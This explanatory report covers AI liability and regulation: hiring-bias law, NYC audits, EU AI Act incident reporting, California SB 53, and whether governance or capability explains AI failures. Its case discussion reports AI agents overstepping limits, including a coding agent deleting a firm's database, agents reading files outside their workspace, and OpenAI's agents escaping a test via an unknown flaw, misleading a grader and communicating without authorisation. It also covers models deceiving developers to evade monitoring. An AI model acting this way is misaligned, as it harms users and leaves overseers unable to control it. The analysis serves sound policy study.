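Federal limits on a cardholder's losses probably wouldn't help the journalist either. They cover card use by someone without authority and exclude purchases that benefit the cardholder. He had given the agent access, and the eggs arrived. But lawmakers wrote these rules with people in mind, and it is uncertain how a court would treat software that was allowed to search but not to buy. He might have a better claim against the agent's provider if it had promised that the agent would ask before paying.

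Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, claims of biased screening now depend more on private lawsuits. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible priority in enforcement. The order's rationale was that the doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination from any difference in outcomes, and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

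Critics object that Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and that a president can't repeal a statute. They also argue that the doctrine is especially important for trained models because it covers unintentional barriers. The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination, as it did in the iTutorGroup case, but that rarely helps against a filter trained on past hires.

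A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII without the EEOC's support, after filing a complaint with the agency and receiving a notice of their right to sue. But without that support, they lose an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. A disparate impact claim under Title VII can win lost pay and a court order but not punitive damages or compensation for distress, so lawyers have little reason to take on one person's case.

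Older applicants are in a weaker position. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but two federal appeals courts have since held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring them. An employer can also defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups.

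### Audits and notices in American law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires testing of hiring tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, says an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it ensures that a bias audit has been done and gives the required notices. The audit must have been done within the year before the tool is used, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* adds that the auditor must be independent and that the employer must publish the results, including impact ratios, on its website.

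The city's rules require ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. An audit of the logistics company's filter would therefore leave out its ratio of 0.5 for older applicants. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might cite the figure in a lawsuit under another law.

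Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, which under the city's rules roughly means that the score outweighs every other factor or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the tool needs no audit. By early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, a systematic search had found only 116 published audits. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit.

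In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Investigators also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, and staff routed only three correctly.

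The department received two complaints in two years, which is little evidence of compliance because applicants can't tell from an ordinary rejection whether the employer skipped an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the city's plans to improve enforcement, and New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

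California encourages employers to test for bias but does not require an audit. Rules from the California Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, including hiring decisions.

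Colorado went further in 2024, but its law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law drops the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. A Colorado applicant may therefore learn that software influenced a rejection, but the employer won't have had to check whether the software treats groups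 differently.

Congress could override some of these laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

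### The EU AI Act's rules for screening

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk by its intended use. The list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide promotions and dismissals. It also includes systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for essential public benefits, or risk and pricing for life and health insurance. The résumé filter is high-risk, and Amsterdam's Smart Check probably would have been. A private landlord's tool for choosing tenants is not on the list unless it assesses their creditworthiness.

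The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. For hiring and benefits systems, the provider checks its own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, but an ordinary private employer like the logistics company doesn't have to.

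Under the Act, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The system must allow them to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The Act does not require anyone to measure whether these reviewers catch errors, although people in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment readily followed biased recommendations that they were free to reject.

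These duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a résumé filter in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

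Under the amended Act, if a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to tell the firm about the system's known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms that clearly prohibits high-risk uses of the system.

Some provisions already apply. Since July 2026, organisations have been allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet strict safeguards, but the provision does not oblige them to look for bias. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The shop's chatbot must therefore identify itself as a machine, but the Act sets no accuracy standard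 for its answers about refunds.

### Which failures someone must report

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for an infringement that is widespread across the EU. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

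It is doubtful that anyone has to file such a report today. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the page announcing the guidance, gave August 2026 as the starting date, and the amendment did not change that date. But the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and it exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. On a plain reading, the vendor of a résumé filter sold in 2026 does not have to report anything under Article 73.

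California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a different purpose. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

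- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
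- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The table applies both duties to three typical failures, assuming that the EU's high-risk rules are already in force:

| Event | EU Article 73 | California SB 53 | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A résumé filter ranks older applicants lower without justification | Yes, if the effect is large enough | No | None specific to the event |
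| A lawyer's AI tool invents a case, and the lawyer cites it | No | No | The lawyer must correct the false statement to the court |
| A coding agent deletes a firm's customer database | No | No | In the EU, the firm may have to notify the data protection authority |

The biased ranking is the only one of the three that Article 73 would cover. As an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights, the European Commission gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Age is also a protected ground under EU law. However, the draft guidance limits reporting to significant interference with rights "on a large scale" and gives no number. The filter that passed 60 of 400 older applicants might not qualify if only one company used it, but it surely would if 200 did.

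The vendor's reporting deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the incident, and it may not notice age discrimination if it never sees the applicants' ages. The employer could calculate selection rates by age, but it would then be reporting evidence of its own discrimination.

The invented citation fails the first step of the test because the Act's high-risk list covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not those that help lawyers. If a judge's research tool had invented the case, the tool would be a high-risk system, but a single false citation would probably still be too minor to report.

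The deleted database falls outside Article 73 because a general coding agent isn't on the high-risk list. Even for a high-risk system, Article 73 would require a report only if the loss was serious. Under the draft guidance, the factors for judging property damage include whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose and whether anyone can restore it, so a full recovery like the one at PocketOS would make a report less likely to be required. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, however, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, and the firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. California's data breach law wouldn't cover the deletion because it applies to data acquired without authorisation.

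The company that made the underlying model may have a separate duty to report. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). One small firm's recoverable loss is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

SB 53 excludes all three events because they involve no deaths, no billion-dollar loss and no deception of the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to being covered, because OpenAI's agents tried to mislead a grader in a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI is the first to judge whether this amounted to subverting its controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

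The public may learn little even when a developer reports an incident. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Those summaries will do little to fill the gaps in the voluntary incident databases.

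## Whether governance or capability explains these failures

Most laws on AI failures put duties on the organisations that build or use AI systems. If governance explains these failures better than model capability does, those organisations could have prevented them, so it makes sense to put the duties on them.

### The case for governance

A model's output does harm only when it is used, as in a hiring decision or a court filing, or when the model has the means to act on it, such as a database password. The organisation that allows this use or access can limit it, add a check or refuse it without a better model.

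None of the three failures requires an advanced model. iTutorGroup's platform allegedly applied two age limits that a person had programmed. Air Canada's chatbot may have followed a script. Any simple program with PocketOS's access token could have deleted the same data.

The same model's behaviour can also vary widely between products. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the violation rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by 26.6 percentage points across four coding products, while the widest gap between two models in one product was 15.9 points. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon similarly argue that a more capable model may not fix a failure caused by how an organisation set up its agent.

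### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, makes the broadest empirical case for this view. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The study drew on more than 200 records from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which the use of AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional:

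- AI failures, in which a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results. An algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of the people in the programme.
- Failures of human oversight. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who took English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings, and human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The government then cancelled thousands of visas.
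- Integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staff to expected customers, which left workers with unpredictable hours and pay.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities, and that the context and governance of a system's design, testing and deployment matter more.

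The study's evidence is that many of the harmful systems were tools built for one purpose, and it doesn't calculate a correlation. Such cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but not that advanced ones are no more dangerous. Comparing them would require the amount of harm per use at each level of capability, and the database doesn't record how often systems were used. Hoffmann's conclusion also covers design and testing, so a model that its provider trained badly would count as evidence that governance explains the failures.

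Hoffmann tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other unintentional mechanism. Hoffmann takes this as a sign that organisations keep using AI for tasks it can't yet perform reliably. That fits both the capability and governance explanations, since the systems weren't good enough and organisations chose to use them anyway.

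### What went wrong in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines the stage at which incidents went wrong. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. Two of them trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. They could assign more than one failure to an incident.

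| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | A use the developer had not anticipated (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Use-related failures appear in 60 percent of the incidents, but most of these are malicious uses, such as scams and pornography made with faked images of real people. Those harms are serious but differ in kind from the three failures discussed here, so the 60 percent figure supports the governance claim less than it seems to. Without the malicious cases, 103 incidents with a use-related failure remain, compared with up to 118 for development and evaluation.

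Many of the remaining use-related failures also have little to do with checking or permissions. The largest group, with 80 incidents, is undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as AI art on a book cover. Only 23 involve what Li and colleagues call improper use, where someone relies on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the result. The study covers only generative AI, so it leaves out most screening systems.

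Its most useful finding concerns false court citations, which Li and colleagues attributed to two failures: the system hallucinated, and the person who filed the document used the system improperly. They judged that the harm required both. If they are right, preventing either failure would have prevented the harm, so the question of which one "really" caused it has no answer. It is more useful to ask which one somebody could have prevented more easily.

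### The case for capability

The opposing view is that some of these failures originate in training. Kalai and colleagues showed that a well-calibrated base model will get some facts wrong if it had no way to learn them. A shop can't stop its chatbot's model from generating false promises, though it can block them before they reach a customer. Reviewers also miss some errors, so more will usually get through when a model makes more of them.

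Models with identical permissions also behave differently from one another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 percent across four models. The rate varied much more across models than across the three software frameworks, the opposite of what Qu and colleagues found.

The two results are easier to reconcile given that Zhang and colleagues deliberately left every forbidden action possible. The frameworks differed in their built-in instructions and working methods, but none of them blocked those actions. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of model matters when an agent is able to take forbidden actions, but it did not test how much narrower permissions would have helped.

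The most worrying argument for capability is that a stronger agent can get past limits that would have stopped a weaker one. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI's agents began the Hugging Face break-in by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages. A less skilled agent would probably have stayed inside the test environment. A firm that switches to a newer model could therefore find that its existing permissions and checks no longer work.

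### Too little capability, too much, and disposition

These arguments use "capability" in two senses. Suppose the coding agent repairing a test setup finds a password. If it fails to identify that the password opens the live database, it isn't capable enough for the job. If the password doesn't work and the agent breaks in through an unknown software flaw, it is more capable than the firm designed its safeguards to handle. A more capable model would make the first problem less likely and the second more likely.

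A model's disposition to respect limits is a third factor. If two agents both know that a database is live and have the skill to access it, one may still stop to ask the developer while the other proceeds without asking.

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that lacked both ability and restraint. A user asked the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before completing the task.

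Task success didn't predict whether agents stayed within their authority in these tests, but consulting the user did. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Consulting the user may not explain all of the difference, because agents might ask more often when a limit is easy to notice. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.3 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

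Developers can train a model's disposition separately from its skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that training for safe behaviour made models much less vulnerable than one would expect from general improvements in capability.

Reliability can also lag behind skill. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in agents' reliability over 24 months of model development. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43 percent chance of succeeding all eight times. A firm that leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. The paper dates from February, before GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so the gap between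 skill and reliability may have narrowed.

Disposition doesn't belong clearly to either capability or governance. The provider shapes it through training, which the deployer can't change, but the deployer chooses the model and writes instructions that affect how often the agent stops to ask. Counting disposition under either explanation would make that explanation look stronger.

### Two questions for each case

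Two questions help separate the explanations: whether the harm would have occurred with the same model in a more tightly controlled deployment, and whether it would have occurred in the same deployment with a model that was more capable or more inclined to respect limits.

| Case | Same model, tighter deployment | Better model, same deployment |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup's alleged age limits | No harm if the company removes the rule | Same harm, because the rule rejects people whatever the model can do |
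| False citations in *Mata v. Avianca* | No harm if someone looks up every case before filing | **Uncertain:** a newer model invents fewer cases but may still misquote real ones |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No harm if no token within the agent's reach can delete live data | **Uncertain:** a better model might see the danger or stop to ask |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | **Uncertain:** the agents had already defeated one barrier | **Uncertain:** more skill could make the attack worse, and more restraint could prevent it |
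| Anthropic's three incidents, July 2026 | No harm if the test machines have no internet connection | **Uncertain:** newer models behave better in simulations, but not reliably |

Only the iTutorGroup case has a firm answer in both columns, and it is also the only one that may not have involved a trained model.

A better model would have made the deletion at PocketOS less likely, but an access token with narrower permissions would have made it impossible. In OpenAI's tests of agents that meet a barrier, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it far less often than its predecessor, but still did so in about a fifth of runs, which is too often for a firm to trust it with the only copy of a database.

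Anthropic's incidents come closest to a real comparison between models. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the company blamed misconfigured test infrastructure, incorrect information given to the models and insufficient monitoring. Yet its models behaved differently under these conditions. Lu and Bengio point out that an older model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The newer model had already broken into a company's application by then, so stopping only limited the harm. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different targets.

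In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company found concerning. Both had identified the scenario as a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real system.

The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest to classify, because only OpenAI's own later tests suggest that its usual safeguards would have prevented it. Lu and Bengio sort the problems from this break-in, the other test incidents and the gym booking into ten types. They place two types mainly in the model, five mainly in the system around it, and three in both.

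Better investigations could resolve some of this uncertainty. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. These details would let researchers recreate an incident and change one factor at a time, as the Texas A&M team did with the Replit deletion. METR's own review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

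### The hindsight objection

The first column of the table favours governance too easily, because we can imagine a deployment as strict as we like. An agent with no access to anything can't delete a database, for example. After an accident, someone can always name a safeguard that would have prevented it, but beforehand that safeguard was one of hundreds the firm could have adopted. If every missing safeguard counts as a failure of governance, no case could count against the claim that governance is to blame, so the claim explains nothing.

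The governance claim therefore needs a standard for what was reasonable and affordable at the time. Negligence law offers one. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a backup that the agent can't reach costs $600 a year and losing the database would cost $200,000. The backup is worth buying if the chance of losing the database exceeds 0.3 percent a year.

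The objection is still partly right. A hundred such precautions, each against a different unlikely accident, would cost the firm $60,000 a year, and most of them might not be worth the money. But a separate backup also protects against employees' mistakes, hackers and broken disks, so the firm can justify buying one without predicting that an agent will find a forgotten token.

Firms rarely know *P*, so the warnings they received beforehand are often better evidence. In Arkansas, people kept complaining about cuts to their care, but neither the agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. In the English test case, the system flagged 97 percent of recordings, which was reason enough to doubt it at the time.

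The cases in the table meet this standard to different degrees. Federal law had banned age discrimination in hiring for decades, and removing an age limit takes almost no effort. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before ChatGPT existed, and Mata's lawyers stood by theirs even after the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases.

The PocketOS case is less clear. Crane didn't know what the token could do, and he and Railway disagree about whether tokens with narrower permissions existed. The lack of a recent backup outside the agent's reach is harder to excuse. Railway could presumably also have extended its existing 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

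Nobody could have expected OpenAI to repair a flaw that was unknown at the time. But one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between agents in late May, and the tests continued until July, so criticism of OpenAI's monitoring from late May onwards doesn't depend on hindsight.

Anthropic could have checked its test machines for internet access before it started testing. According to Virtualization Review, it halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and found all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Regular searches would therefore have been feasible. However, Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and its search missed a fourth incident.

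Hoffmann's count of AI failures can't show how often organisations fall short of such a standard. Hoffmann notes that these failures mean either that existing methods of testing and managing risk are inadequate or that organisations don't apply them properly. Only the second is clearly a failure of governance, and the study doesn't divide the 89 incidents between the two. Where no adequate test exists, an organisation can still decide not to use the system, but whether it is reasonable to give up the benefits depends on what is at stake.

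### A narrower claim for each failure

The claim that governance explains these failures is strongest for discrimination. An organisation decides what its screening system predicts, which inputs it uses and where to set the cut-off. If it chooses a bad target, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted health spending, a more accurate model will reproduce the problem more accurately. An employer that knows which groups its applicants belong to can also compare selection rates at little cost. But governance doesn't explain every gap. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same prompt, and some favoured different groups, so part of the difference came from the models themselves.

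When a model invents information, governance explains the resulting harm better than it explains the invention. The model's training and knowledge largely determine how often it makes things up, although giving it the right documents helps. The deployer decides whether anyone checks the output before someone relies on it. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, so a false one in a court filing is mostly a failure of checking. But a doctor may have no record of an appointment except the AI scribe's notes, so the model's error rate matters much more, and the clinic's main decision is whether to use the scribe at all.

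Permissions limit how much damage an overreaching agent can do, while its disposition affects how often it tries to exceed its authority. Governance is therefore the better explanation when an agent uses access it never needed, as at PocketOS. That explanation holds only as long as the agent can't bypass its permissions. Once it can find unknown flaws in the software that confines it, a narrower credential may not be enough, and the deployer has to rely more on the model's restraint and on someone noticing the attempt in time.
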